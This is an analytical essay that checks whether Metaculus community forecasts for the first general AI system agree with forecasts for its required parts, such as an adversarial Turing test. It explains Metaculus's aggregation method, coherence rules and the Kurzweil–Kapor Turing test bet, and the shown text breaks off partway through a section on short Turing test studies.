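# Do Metaculus's AGI dates agree with the forecasts for their required parts?

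## The general AI question and how its date is produced

Metaculus is a forecasting website, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin. Anyone can register, give probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. The site combines the individual forecasts on each question into one public figure, the community prediction. Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market, because users state what they believe and trade nothing, though people sometimes mistake it for a betting exchange. Its best-known AI forecast is the date of the first "general AI system", which readers commonly treat as a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The forecast is appealing because it is free, changes with the news, draws on some 1,900 contributors and reduces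 a long dispute to a month and a year. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours lists the question among the sources for its February 2026 podcast page *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. The press uses it too, with varying care. The Decoder's spring 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* took the year in its headline from an easier companion question, when the general AI question stood at October 2031.

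Metaculus defines a general AI system by four tests, and it also runs separate questions on some of those tests or on close versions of them. A system that must pass all four tests cannot arrive before some system has passed each of them, so the forecast date for the whole should never be earlier than the date for a part. A composite question resolves (Metaculus's word for declaring the outcome) only when one system has met several listed criteria. A component question is a separate question about one of those criteria or a close version of it. Comparing the two kinds requires knowing exactly what the composite question requires and where its date comes from.

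### The four criteria

Matthew Barnett (2020) posed Metaculus question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened on 23 August 2020. A mirror on the play-money betting site Manifold, under the same title, reproduces the opening definition. It defines an AI system as "a single unified software system" that can satisfy the criteria, "all completable by at least some humans". The second phrase requires only that some humans can pass each test, and very few people could pass all four.

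The first requirement is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges converse with hidden partners and try to tell the machine from the humans. Participants can send each other text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The system must "reliably pass", but the same criterion accepts a single demonstration as sufficient. It is unclear whether that demonstration must be evidence of reliability, which would rule out a lucky pass before a handful of judges, or whether one pass is enough regardless of what would happen on a second try. The second reading gives an earlier date. Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed, and they may accept one that is "sufficiently similar" to the test described, but the criterion doesn't specify which features may differ.

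The second criterion is general robotic ability. The system must assemble a large scale model of a car on its own when given suitable arms and hands and human-readable instructions. A forum post copied by Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, names the kit as a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4" at 1:8 scale. An equivalent kit also counts, and a single demonstration, or a sufficiently similar one, is enough. The Decoder mistakenly described the task as assembling a car, which is much harder than assembling a model of one.

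The other two criteria are scores on published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. On a multi-subject exam compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the system must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. On a set of programming problems called APPS, it must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems on the first attempt. These thresholds leave little room for interpretation, so administrators have most of their discretion over the Turing test and the robot criterion, which have no standard scoring method. Anyone forecasting the composite has to guess how generously administrators will judge those two.

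A single system must meet all of these requirements. The question gives examples of what "unified" means, such as explaining its reasoning on an exam question, or reporting its progress and identifying objects aloud while it builds the model car. The software designer Andy Matuschak quotes the parallel clause from the easier question, which states the purpose more directly. The system should "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for tasks of this kind, and the clause is not meant as an extra test of introspection. The question would therefore stay open if four laboratories each passed one test with a different program.

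How much integration is enough remains unclear. A language model that hands the motor work to a separately trained robot controller and describes what the arms are doing could meet both of the examples, but a strict reader could still count two sub-systems. If the strict reading prevails, the general AI date could come years after the last component is achieved. The delay could be short under a lenient reading, because a developer might join the parts together once they all exist.

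A public demonstration can resolve the question, but so can a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The developers' route matters for the comparison with the component questions because a company could in principle resolve the composite question without ever staging a formal Turing test.

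Whichever route comes first, only Metaculus's administrators can resolve the question, according to the site's FAQ. They can enter a date or a result beyond the end of the scale. They can also void the question, marking it "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear or "Annulled" if the question itself is unclear despite clear facts. One of the site's examples is a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which administrators had to void because the text never defined the word. The terms "sufficiently similar" and "unified" could cause the same problem. Metaculus does not score voided questions, so the chance that the general AI question will be voided gives forecasters no reason to change their dates.

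### From many forecasts to one date

According to Metaculus's forecasting guide, users answer a date question by dragging sliders to place and widen a bell curve over a time scale. They can combine up to five curves and give each a weight, so someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or much later can draw two humps. The scale of the general AI question has an open upper end, which lets users assign probability to dates after the scale ends. Users who think the event may never happen put that probability there too.

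The site stores each forecast entered with the sliders as a cumulative curve, which gives the user's probability that the event will have happened by each date on the scale. The developer documentation on Mintlify shows the curve as a list of about 200 rising values between 0 and 1. The points that get most of the attention are the median date, where the curve crosses 50%, and the quartiles, where it crosses 25% and 75%.

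To combine the curves, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. The combined curve is a weighted average:

F(t) = Σ e^√n · Fₙ(t) / Σ e^√n

Fₙ(t) is the nth forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by date t. The published median is the date at which F reaches one half.

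For date questions, Metaculus averages users' forecast curves and then takes the median of the result. The FAQ's short description of the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency, fits yes-or-no questions better. Averaging first can give a different date from taking the median of users' own median dates. Suppose three equally weighted users give the event an 80%, a 50% and a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2030. The middle user's median is the end of 2030, but the average probability is 45%, so the community median is later. A few people with very late or very spread-out forecasts can therefore make the published date later, although each has only one vote.

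Recency weighting probably affects the date more than most people who quote it realise. If all 1,900 forecasters had a standing forecast, the formula would give half of the total weight to about the newest 60 forecasts and nine tenths to about the newest 190. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that a substantial change takes roughly as many new or updated forecasts as the square root of the number of forecasters, which is about 44 here. The weighting is useful because a forecast made in 2021 is of little value in 2026. But it also means that the date largely reflects the views of people who forecast recently, and a big news story may well attract different forecasters than a quiet month does.

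The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question opens, to keep the first few answers from anchoring the rest. After that, users can see it before they enter their own forecasts, unless they switch it off. Metaculus excludes automated forecasters from the community prediction by default.

### The record since 2020

When the question was new, the median forecast was about 50 years away. The table gives the readings for which a dated page or report exists. Four of them don't come from the question's own page. The two oldest were reported by The Decoder. The value for 30 October 2025 comes from a list of related forecasts on the page for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The value for 15 March 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page and is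 consistent with the forecast date of August 2032 shown on Metaculus itself two weeks later.

| Reading | Median date | Quartiles | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | – | about 35 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | about 8.5 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | about 5 | Metaculus |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | – | 8.0 | Barnett |
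| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 | 7.6 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 31 March 2026 | August 2032 | – | 6.4 | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – | 3.4 | Metaculus |

The largest change in the median was a drop of about 26 years between spring 2022 and spring 2023, which The Decoder attributed to progress in language models, including GPT-4. Every later reading in the table falls between 2030 and 2033. The median moved three and a half years later between February and October 2025, but had moved back by December 2026. The dates predicted in February 2025 and December 2026 are only eleven days apart, but the forecasts were made 22 months apart, so the later forecasters expected a much shorter wait.

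The latest fall, from August 2032 to April 2030, took about eight months, while the number of forecasters rose only from roughly 1,800 to 1,900. Given the weights, a hundred newcomers could account for much of the change, though regular users who revised their forecasts may have contributed as much. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its own timelines, and by December users had added that update to the page as a factor affecting the date. It is impossible to tell from the total whether many of them changed their forecasts because of it.

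These swings limit how precisely the composite can be compared with its components. Comparing a general AI date from February 2025 with a component date from October 2025 could introduce an error of more than three years just because the readings were taken at different times. Even the two October readings, taken 17 days apart, differ by four months. A gap of a few months between questions read in different weeks is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, and only same-day readings are safe to compare.

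In February 2025, the community gave a 25% chance that a general AI system would arrive by 10 October 2026. The question was still open after that date, an outcome the community had given a 75% chance. The middle half of the February forecast covered about eleven and a half years, while that of the forecast at the end of October 2025 covered nearly seventeen. Both ranges extend further after the median than before it. In the October forecast, the lower quartile is less than five years before the median and the upper quartile is twelve years after it. Quoting "June 2033" alone leaves out this uncertainty.

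### The change of closing date

In October 2025 the question was still set to close on 24 December 2199. By March 2026 Metaculus had moved the closing date to 2080, and the time scale on the March copy of the page ended in 2079.

Cutting off the scale at 2080 should have little effect on the median. It combines the probability that users had placed on later years into a single figure for "later than the scale", which leaves a median in the 2030s and an upper quartile in the 2040s unchanged. But the forecast no longer shows how that probability is spread over the later years, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2100 looks the same as one who never expects it. In February 2025, under the old scale, Metaculus could report that the community put 1.7% on dates after 2199.

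People making new forecasts will probably put less weight on distant decades on the 60-year scale than they would have on the 180-year scale, because the far end is closer and the starting curve spans fewer years. If so, the upper quartile would move somewhat earlier over time, and the median slightly earlier. But the new scale is also more precise. If its 200 or so steps are even, each covers less than four months, compared with about eleven on the old scale. The exact days in the older readings come more from interpolation than from anyone's judgement.

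By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. Moving the closing date from 2199 to 2080 cut that period from about 18 years to about six. If the site applies the default to forecasts made before the change, it began withdrawing the earliest ones, from August 2020, in August 2026. They carried almost no weight by then, so their removal would hardly affect the published date.

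None of this explains the fall to April 2030 very well. The change of scale came during the small drift from June 2033 to September 2032 and may have contributed to it. The much bigger drop came after March 2026, when the new closing date was already in place.

Metaculus computes a separate curve for each question, based on the users who forecast on it and the order in which they last did so. On 30 October 2025, the general AI question had about 1,800 forecasters and the easier question about 1,700, and such groups can overlap to any degree. The calculation doesn't compare curves across questions, so if a composite date is earlier than the date for one of its parts, the site will publish both.

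## What a consistent set of forecasts must satisfy

A contradiction between two forecasts is easiest to see as a bet. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that a general AI system will arrive by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance that any AI will pass the adversarial Turing test by then. A general AI system has to pass that test, so a pass must be at least as likely as general AI. An opponent can exploit the mistake by selling this person, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if general AI arrives in time, and buying from them, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an AI passes the test in time. If both events happen, the payouts cancel out, and if neither happens, neither ticket pays, so the opponent keeps the 15-cent difference either way. If an AI passes the test but general AI doesn't arrive in time, the opponent collects another dollar.

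A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and probabilities are coherent if they don't allow one. Market makers quote prices at which others may trade, and *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the risk of a Dutch book as a reason for them to keep those prices coherent. Metaculus users don't trade, so nobody there can profit from a contradiction between two forecasts and bring them back into agreement by trading.

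*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests language models' forecasts against ten rules of this kind. Two of the rules apply to the general AI question. Under the Consequence rule, an event can't have a higher probability than another event it implies. The And rule limits the probability that two events both happen, based on the probability of each.

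### The ordering rule

Let T be the date of the composite question's event, and let T₁ to T₄ be the dates of the events in four component questions, one for each criterion. A component question is nested in the composite if its event must have happened whenever the composite's event has happened. If all four are nested, then

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Nobody knows these dates yet, but the inequality holds in every possible future, so it also limits the probabilities. Write F(t) for the probability that the composite event has happened by date t, and Fᵢ(t) for the same probability for component i. In every future where the composite event has happened by date t, all four component events have happened by then too. All four together can't be more likely than any one of them, so for every date t

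F(t) ≤ min(F₁(t), F₂(t), F₃(t), F₄(t))

General AI requires every component, so it can't be more likely by a given date than its least likely component. If the community gives the model-car requirement a 20% chance of being met by 2029, it can't coherently give general AI more than 20% by then, however well language models do on exams.

Metaculus publishes dates more prominently than probabilities, so it helps to restate the rule in dates. Suppose the composite forecast reaches 25% in March 2029. Every component must have at least a 25% chance by then, so each of them reached 25% in March 2029 or earlier. The same argument works for any probability p. If q(p) is the date by which the composite forecast reaches p, and qᵢ(p) is the matching date for component i, then

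q(p) ≥ max(q₁(p), q₂(p), q₃(p), q₄(p))

The composite's median date must be no earlier than the latest component median, and each of its quartiles must be no earlier than the latest matching component quartile. One component may have the latest median and another the latest upper quartile. An inversion is a composite forecast that is earlier than a component forecast at any of these points.

The rule limits only how early the general AI date can be. A date 30 years after the last component date would be strange but consistent.

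### What the median can miss

Comparing only the medians, which are the headline numbers, leaves out most of each forecast. The forum post *Metaculus and medians* gives an example from a question about monkeypox infections in 2022. The community prediction shown at the top was about 248,000 infections, but the same forecast gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. In the discussion below the post, its author accepted that the median suits dates better than it suits infection counts, but added that the tails of a date forecast also matter a lot.

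They matter for consistency because two curves can be in the right order in the middle and in the wrong order at an end. Compare the general AI forecast of 30 October 2025 with an invented forecast for a nested component question on the same day:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI question | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Invented component | January 2030 | January 2032 | January 2036 |
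| In the right order? | No | Yes | Yes |

The two forecasts conflict at the 25% mark, although their medians are in a consistent order, with the composite's 17 months after the component's. The composite forecast reaches 25% by October 2028, while the component forecast doesn't reach 25% until January 2030. Anyone who held both would think the whole more likely than one of its parts to arrive by late 2028. This can easily happen when the composite forecast is much more spread out than the component forecast, as it often will be if users are unsure what the composite question requires.

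Comparing the quartiles as well catches many of these cases, but the curves can also cross between the three points or beyond them. Metaculus offers a cumulative view of each forecast, which shows the probability by any date. If users put more than a quarter of the probability after the end of a question's time scale, the upper quartile has no date on the scale, but readers can still use this view to compare the two questions' probabilities by a shared date.

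### How likely all four are together

The chance that all the criteria will be met can't exceed the chance for the least likely one, and it is usually lower. Take four criteria, A to D, with invented chances of 0.58, 0.76, 0.93 and 0.45 that some system will have met each of them by the end of 2030. The chance that systems will have met all four by then is at most 0.45, the chance for D. It equals 0.45 only if A, B and C have also been met in every future in which D has. Otherwise it is lower, by an amount that depends on how strongly the four are correlated.

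If they are independent, meaning that news about one says nothing about the others, the chances multiply:

0.58 × 0.76 × 0.93 × 0.45 ≈ 0.18

The lowest possible chance that all four criteria are met is 0. The chances of missing each criterion are 0.42, 0.24, 0.07 and 0.55, which add up to 1.28. Because the total is above 1, the failures could be spread out so that at least one criterion is unmet in every possible future. In general, the lower limit for four events is the sum of their chances minus 3, or zero if that is negative. Here the chances of meeting the criteria add up to 2.72, so the limit is zero. Paleka and colleagues give the two-event version, which subtracts 1.

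AI falls between these two extremes. The criteria share causes, such as investment, computing power and better training methods, so if one is met early, the others probably will be too. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the chances for A to D are 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 and 0.75, and if it is slow they are 0.36, 0.57, 0.86 and 0.15. The averages are still 0.58, 0.76, 0.93 and 0.45. If the criteria are otherwise independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.57 with fast progress and 0.03 with slow progress, or about 0.30 overall. Even this strong common cause, which makes D five times as likely with fast progress as with slow, raises the chance of meeting all four less than half of the way from its value under independence to the ceiling.

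### The effect of requiring one system

Because a single unified system must meet all four criteria, the date of the composite question's event is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄) + D

where D is the delay between the last component event and the arrival of one system that can do everything. The delay can be zero but never negative. It lowers the composite probability further. If all four criteria have a 0.30 chance of being met by the end of 2030, and there is an 80% chance in that case that one system can meet them all by then, the composite's chance is 0.24. The requirement also removes the lower limit entirely. Even if four separate systems were certain to pass the four tests by 2030, a forecaster could coherently give the composite no chance at all by that date.

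A composite median that exactly equals the latest component median is therefore a bold forecast. If both are June 2033 and the latest component is the model car, the composite and the model car each have a 50% chance of happening by that date. Because the composite can't happen without the model car, the two probabilities can be equal only if both events happen by June 2033 in the same futures. Whenever a robot has built the car by then, other systems must also have passed the remaining tests, and one system must already combine all of these abilities. This assumes near-perfect correlation between the criteria and no delay that carries the composite past June 2033.

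The assumption about correlation matters less when all but one of the criteria are almost certain to be met by the date in question. If systems had already passed three of the four tests, the composite date could match the date for the remaining test without inconsistency, even with no correlation, and only the delay would be in dispute. But when two or more criteria are still in real doubt, a composite date that passes the check by a few months may be much too early.

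### From one forecaster to a crowd

The rule concerns one person's beliefs, but a community prediction combines many people's forecasts. The combined forecasts still satisfy the rule if the same people answer both questions, each person's answers are coherent, and each person has the same weight in both.

To prove this for averages, pick any date t. Forecaster j gives the composite the probability Cⱼ and the component the probability Kⱼ by that date, and has weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. Coherence means that Cⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for every forecaster. Multiplying both sides by the same positive weight and adding up over all forecasters gives

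Σ wⱼCⱼ ≤ Σ wⱼKⱼ

so the average probability for the composite is no higher than the average for the component.

Combining forecasts by their median also preserves the order. Let m be the weighted median probability for the composite by date t. Forecasters with at least half of the total weight give the composite a probability of m or more, and each of them gives the component at least as high a probability. The component's median probability therefore can't be below m. This holds for every date t, so the component's combined curve is never below the composite's, and its median and quartile dates are never later.

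Other ways of combining forecasts also preserve the order. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (Yu, Taylor and Meng) distinguishes vertical averaging, which averages the probabilities at each date, from horizontal averaging, which averages the dates at each probability. A coherent forecaster's composite date is never earlier than their component date at the same probability, so horizontal averages stay in order too. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) shows that, under certain conditions, the median of the probabilities and the median of the dates give the same curve. The method of combining therefore can't by itself explain an inversion on Metaculus, whether the site averages its users' curves or takes their median.

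The condition that the same people answer with the same weights is much easier to break. Imagine three forecasters, each of whom is coherent, giving these chances by the end of 2030:

| Forecaster | Composite | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 70% |
| Ben | 30% | 40% |
| Chloe | 10% | 20% |

If all three answer both questions with equal weight, the average is 33% for the composite and 43% for the component, so the composite is lower, as it should be. If only Ana and Ben answer the composite question, and only Ben and Chloe answer the component question, the averages become 45% and 30%. One person who bet at those odds would be certain to lose money, yet none of the three has contradicted themselves. The averages are inconsistent because Ana, the optimist, answered only the composite question and Chloe, the pessimist, answered only the component question.

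Different weights can also put the composite above its component, even when the same people forecast on both. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all answer both questions, in the order Chloe, Ben, Ana on the composite and Ana, Ben, Chloe on the component. Metaculus's recency formula gives their forecasts weights of about 22%, 33% and 45%, from oldest to newest. The composite comes out at 39% and the component at 37%, a small inversion caused only by the order in which they forecast.

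The gap between two median dates need not equal the median forecast of the gap, even if the same people answer every question, their answers are weighted the same way, and each person's forecasts are coherent. A commenter on the forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* made this point about the weakly general and general AI questions, whose medians were 57 months apart, and a separate question about the gap, whose median was about 26 months.

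An inversion between community predictions therefore shows that no single person could coherently hold both forecasts, though the users who contributed to them may each be coherent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* treats such incoherence as normal for a panel whose members judge "altogether different, though perhaps logically related, events". One remedy it describes, proposed by Osherson and Vardi, is to replace the panel's numbers with the closest coherent set, measured by squared distance. For a composite at 45% and a component at 30%, the closest coherent pair is 37.5% for both.

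This repair is of limited use. Equal probabilities are coherent only if a complete general AI system always arrives by the deadline when a system passes the component test by then. The repair also splits the error evenly between the two forecasts, although the composite may be much too optimistic and the component about right, or the reverse. Paleka and colleagues found a similar problem when they built a forecaster that adjusted a language model's answers to remove contradictions. The answers became more consistent on the rules it adjusted for, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. A contradiction is good evidence that at least one of two forecasts is wrong, but identifying which one requires other evidence, such as how close current systems are to passing the test.

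### Checking a pair of questions

The same procedure works for every composite and component question.

1. **Test for nesting.** Compare the rules for resolving the two questions, since the titles can mislead. A question about scoring 80% on the coding benchmark would be nested in the general AI question, because any system that scores 90% has also reached 80%. A question about scoring 95% would not be, and its date could coherently be later than the composite's. The ways in which a question can resolve matter as much as the thresholds. A credible statement by developers can resolve the general AI question, so a component question that insists on a formal, staged test isn't strictly nested, even if the test itself is identical.

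2. **Match the readings by day.** Take both forecasts from the same day, because a shift in the median between two readings can create an inversion or hide one.

3. **Compare the median and both quartiles.** The composite should be no earlier at any of the three points. Where a quartile falls beyond the end of a time scale, compare the probabilities by a shared date instead.

4. **Classify the pair.** The pair is consistent if the composite is no earlier at any point compared. A strict violation is an inversion between nested questions on the same day, which no single coherent set of beliefs allows. If the composite is earlier but the questions aren't nested, or the readings come from different days, the pair is only an apparent inversion.

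When a required part is forecast to arrive after AGI itself, the forecasts may really conflict, even if the questions differ slightly. A component question that is slightly stricter than the matching AGI criterion could explain a gap of a few months, but probably not one of ten years. Finding the forecasts consistent is also only weak evidence when the questions aren't nested or the forecasts come from different days, because the mismatch could hide a real violation.

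Tiny violations deserve little attention. Paleka and colleagues make the same allowance for language models, arguing that an election model which gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next isn't worthless. They count a pair of forecasts as failing only when the guaranteed profit from betting against it passes a threshold, set at roughly the level of giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The same threshold corresponds to giving about 50% to an event and 40% to something it implies. On Metaculus, the probability that the component arrives by the composite's median date should be at least 50%. A figure of 48% could come from the order in which people updated their forecasts, while 35% would mean that the two groups of forecasters disagree about something substantial.

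## The adversarial Turing test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), question 11861, is the separate question closest to the first criterion. It opened on 19 July 2022, almost two years after the general AI question, and Matthew Barnett wrote both. Question 11861 specifies who must take part and what counts as a pass, while the general AI question leaves both largely to Metaculus administrators.

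Under Barnett's criteria, a Turing test is any trial in which an AI system is told to pretend to be human, and judges are told to tell it apart from the human participants, called confederates. The trial may use any medium that permits natural language. It is "long" if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is "informed" if every judge and every confederate has an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is "adversarial" if the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the confederates try in good faith to show they are human. Both groups should understand that their only job is to make the AI lose.

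The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, that means rating it above at least one of them. This standard is lenient, because judges guessing at random would rank the AI as least human one time in six, and it can still pass if they do so half the time.

### Could a system pass one test and fail the other?

Question 11861 is a required part of the general AI question only if every route to a general AI announcement includes a Turing test pass that meets 11861's criteria. The table compares the two questions' requirements.

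| | General AI question | Question 11861 | Harder to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours | About equal |
| Media | Text, images and audio files | Any, including text alone | General AI |
| Judges | Told to ask difficult questions | Experts on AI and its failures | 11861 |
| Confederates | No stated expertise | Experts on AI and its failures | 11861 |
| Pass mark | "Reliably pass", with no figure | Half of judges, 20% of confederates | Probably general AI |
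| Evidence | A demonstration, a developers' statement or a committee vote | A credible published account of a test | 11861 |

The nesting fails because 11861 requires judges who are experts on AI. Suppose a laboratory recruits 20 lawyers and journalists as judges, gives each of them two hours and tells them to be as difficult as they can. If the AI fools them, administrators could accept the result for the general AI question, but 11861 would stay open.

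The general AI question could also resolve without question 11861 because it accepts a credible statement by developers as evidence. Question 11861 needs a test that somebody has held and written up, and administrators try to exclude tests with conflicts of interest. That might rule out a company's test of its own model, though the criteria don't say so.

An inversion between these two questions would therefore be only apparent. But the differences that break the nesting all make question 11861 harder, which pushes its date later. If its date is still earlier than the general AI date, those differences can't explain the order.

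The media and the pass mark, by contrast, make the general AI question's Turing test harder than 11861's. A system could pass 11861 in a text chat and then fail the general AI version because its voice recordings sounded wrong. If images and audio added several years, the general AI date could be later than the date for 11861 and still too early for its own Turing clause, but a delay that long looks unlikely. *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻, reports a test in which 54 people each had a one-minute video call with a model from the American company Tavus. Twenty-six of them (48%) took it for a real person, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. One minute is very short, but live video is harder to fake than the audio files that the general AI question requires.

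### The dates compared

Both questions have forecasts from two days in 2025, each with a median and both quartiles. The October figures for the test come from the list of related forecasts beside Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about a bet.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 22 February 2025 | 7 July 2026 | 7 February 2029 | 8 November 2033 |
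| General AI, 22 February 2025 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 |
| Turing test, 30 October 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 May 2029 | October 2033 |
| General AI, 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |

The general AI forecast is later at all three points on both days, so both pairs are consistent. In February, though, the lower quartiles were only three months apart. The general AI forecast gave a 25% chance by 10 October 2026, and the test forecast probably gave about 27% by then, assuming it rose evenly between its lower quartile and its median. If general AI requires passing the test, the chance of general AI by that date, given that an AI has passed the test, is 25 divided by 27, or more than 90%. The February forecasts were therefore coherent but very bold, because they implied that in nearly all futures where an AI passed the test by that date, one system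 would also have met every other criterion.

The same calculation at the general AI median gives about 89% for February and 68% for October. The October figure is easier to defend because it leaves about a one-in-three chance that something else delays general AI after an AI has passed the test.

Few people answered the test question. Between the February and October readings, the general AI median moved 38 months later and the test median only three. The general AI question went from about 1,500 forecasters to 1,800, while the test question went from 171 to 175. With 175 standing forecasts, Metaculus's recency formula gives half of the weight to the newest 17 and about 4% to the newest one. The test median was 11 April 2029 on 19 September, with 174 forecasters, and 10 May 2029 on 17 October, with 175. A single forecaster who expected a later date could have caused that shift. Some of the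 wider margin in October may therefore exist only because many people updated their general AI forecasts and hardly anyone updated their test forecasts.

By 6 December 2026, the general AI median on Metaculus had fallen to 15 April 2030. The last dated reading for the test is from October 2025. If the test median hasn't moved since then, the gap between the two medians has shrunk from about four years to eleven months, and the chance of general AI by April 2030, given a passed test, is back at about 90%.

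An unchanged median for the test would need explaining. The October 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that the test would be passed before 9 November 2026. If nobody had passed it by then and forecasters had learned nothing else, they should have spread that 25% proportionally over later dates. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of a pass, which is around 2031. That is later than the general AI median, so the passage of time alone could have produced an inversion.

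News presumably had the opposite effect. The general AI median moved three years earlier over the same period, and whatever caused that should have made people more optimistic about the Turing test too, though perhaps less so, because faster progress in AI doesn't mean anyone will organise a test. Very few users may also have revisited question 11861. Comparing the two medians on the same day in late 2026 would show whether they were still in the right order.

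The only trace of the test forecast from 2022 to 2024 is in the description of Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which some AI will be able to pass a high-quality Turing test. The description cites a Metaculus median of July 2028 at the time the market opened. It doesn't name the Metaculus question, but 11861 is the obvious candidate. Every recorded general AI median is later than July 2028, including the October 2031 median from spring 2023, so there is no record of forecasters expecting general AI before an AI passes the test. But a single undated figure can't rule out that the order was reversed at some point during those years.

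### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Metaculus has an older Turing test question, Question 3648, with three times as many forecasters. It is based on a $20,000 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, with the money going to a charity of the winner's side. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's prediction that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. On 19 September 2025, the Metaculus community gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass before 2030 under the bet's terms.

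On the same day, the forecast for question 11861 implied a much lower chance. Its median was April 2029 and its upper quartile was December 2033, so the chance of a pass before 2030 was between 50% and 75%. Spreading the probability evenly between those two dates gives about 54%. The two questions differed by roughly 30 percentage points on what looks like the same achievement by the same deadline.

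The terms differ in several ways. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges in each trial interview one computer and three human "foils", who have the same role as confederates. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the foils, personally or by reputation. All four candidates may invent their life stories, and nobody has to be an expert on AI.

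At least two of the three judges must then declare the computer human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

This pass mark is much harder to meet than the one in question 11861. Suppose a machine imitates people so perfectly that three judges rank it and three humans at random, and each judge declares only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The machine would pass 56% of trials under the rules of the bet and 84% under the pass mark of question 11861.

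A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to win. The perfect imitator would win a three-trial session 92% of the time if one win is enough, and 59% of the time if it needs two. A machine that seemed more human than the foils would win more often in both cases, but a forecast of 85% still seems to depend on a generous reading of the rules.

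Two other terms favour Kurzweil. Lay judges are presumably easier to fool than experts, although Kapor or his nominee sits on the three-member committee that appoints the judges and has an incentive to press for people who know how language models fail. More importantly, the rules schedule a final session in 2029, run by the Long Now Foundation, the non-profit that administers the bet, and allow earlier sessions if whoever calls them can pay. Nobody is obliged to organise a test for question 11861, so an AI capable of passing could exist for years before anyone assembled the experts and published the result.

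That could account for a good part of the difference. For both figures to be right, an AI would have to pass the expert test before 2030 in fewer than two thirds of the futures in which Kurzweil wins, because 54 is 64% of 85. In the rest, it's plausible that nobody would have held the stricter test, or that experts would have identified a machine that fooled laypeople.

Judging by prices on Manifold, the rules seem to be only part of the explanation. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which only the foundation's announcement can settle, stood at 60% in July 2025. In November, a list of related markets beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed two markets on the bet, at 52% and 55%. Manifold's traders use play money, so their prices are not fully reliable, but they were forecasting the bet itself, and their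 estimates were close to what Metaculus users implied for the expert test.

Some of the gap may come from how Metaculus combines forecasts. It averages users' curves for date questions like 11861 but seems to take a median for yes-or-no questions like 3648, the bet. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore pull down the forecast for 11861 while barely changing the forecast for the bet. The two questions also had different groups of forecasters, 524 on the bet and 174 on the test.

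Both figures are consistent with the general AI forecast of autumn 2025, which put the chance of general AI before 2030 somewhere between 25% and 50%. But the choice between them matters for the forecast of December 2026, which puts that chance just under 50%. That forecast leaves ample room for the other criteria to fail if the chance of a passed Turing test is 85%, but almost none if it is 54%.

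### What five and fifteen minutes show about two hours

The best evidence on how close AI is to passing comes from much shorter tests. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first results circulated in 2025) describes a test in which an interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Rounds lasted at most five minutes and typically contained eight messages.

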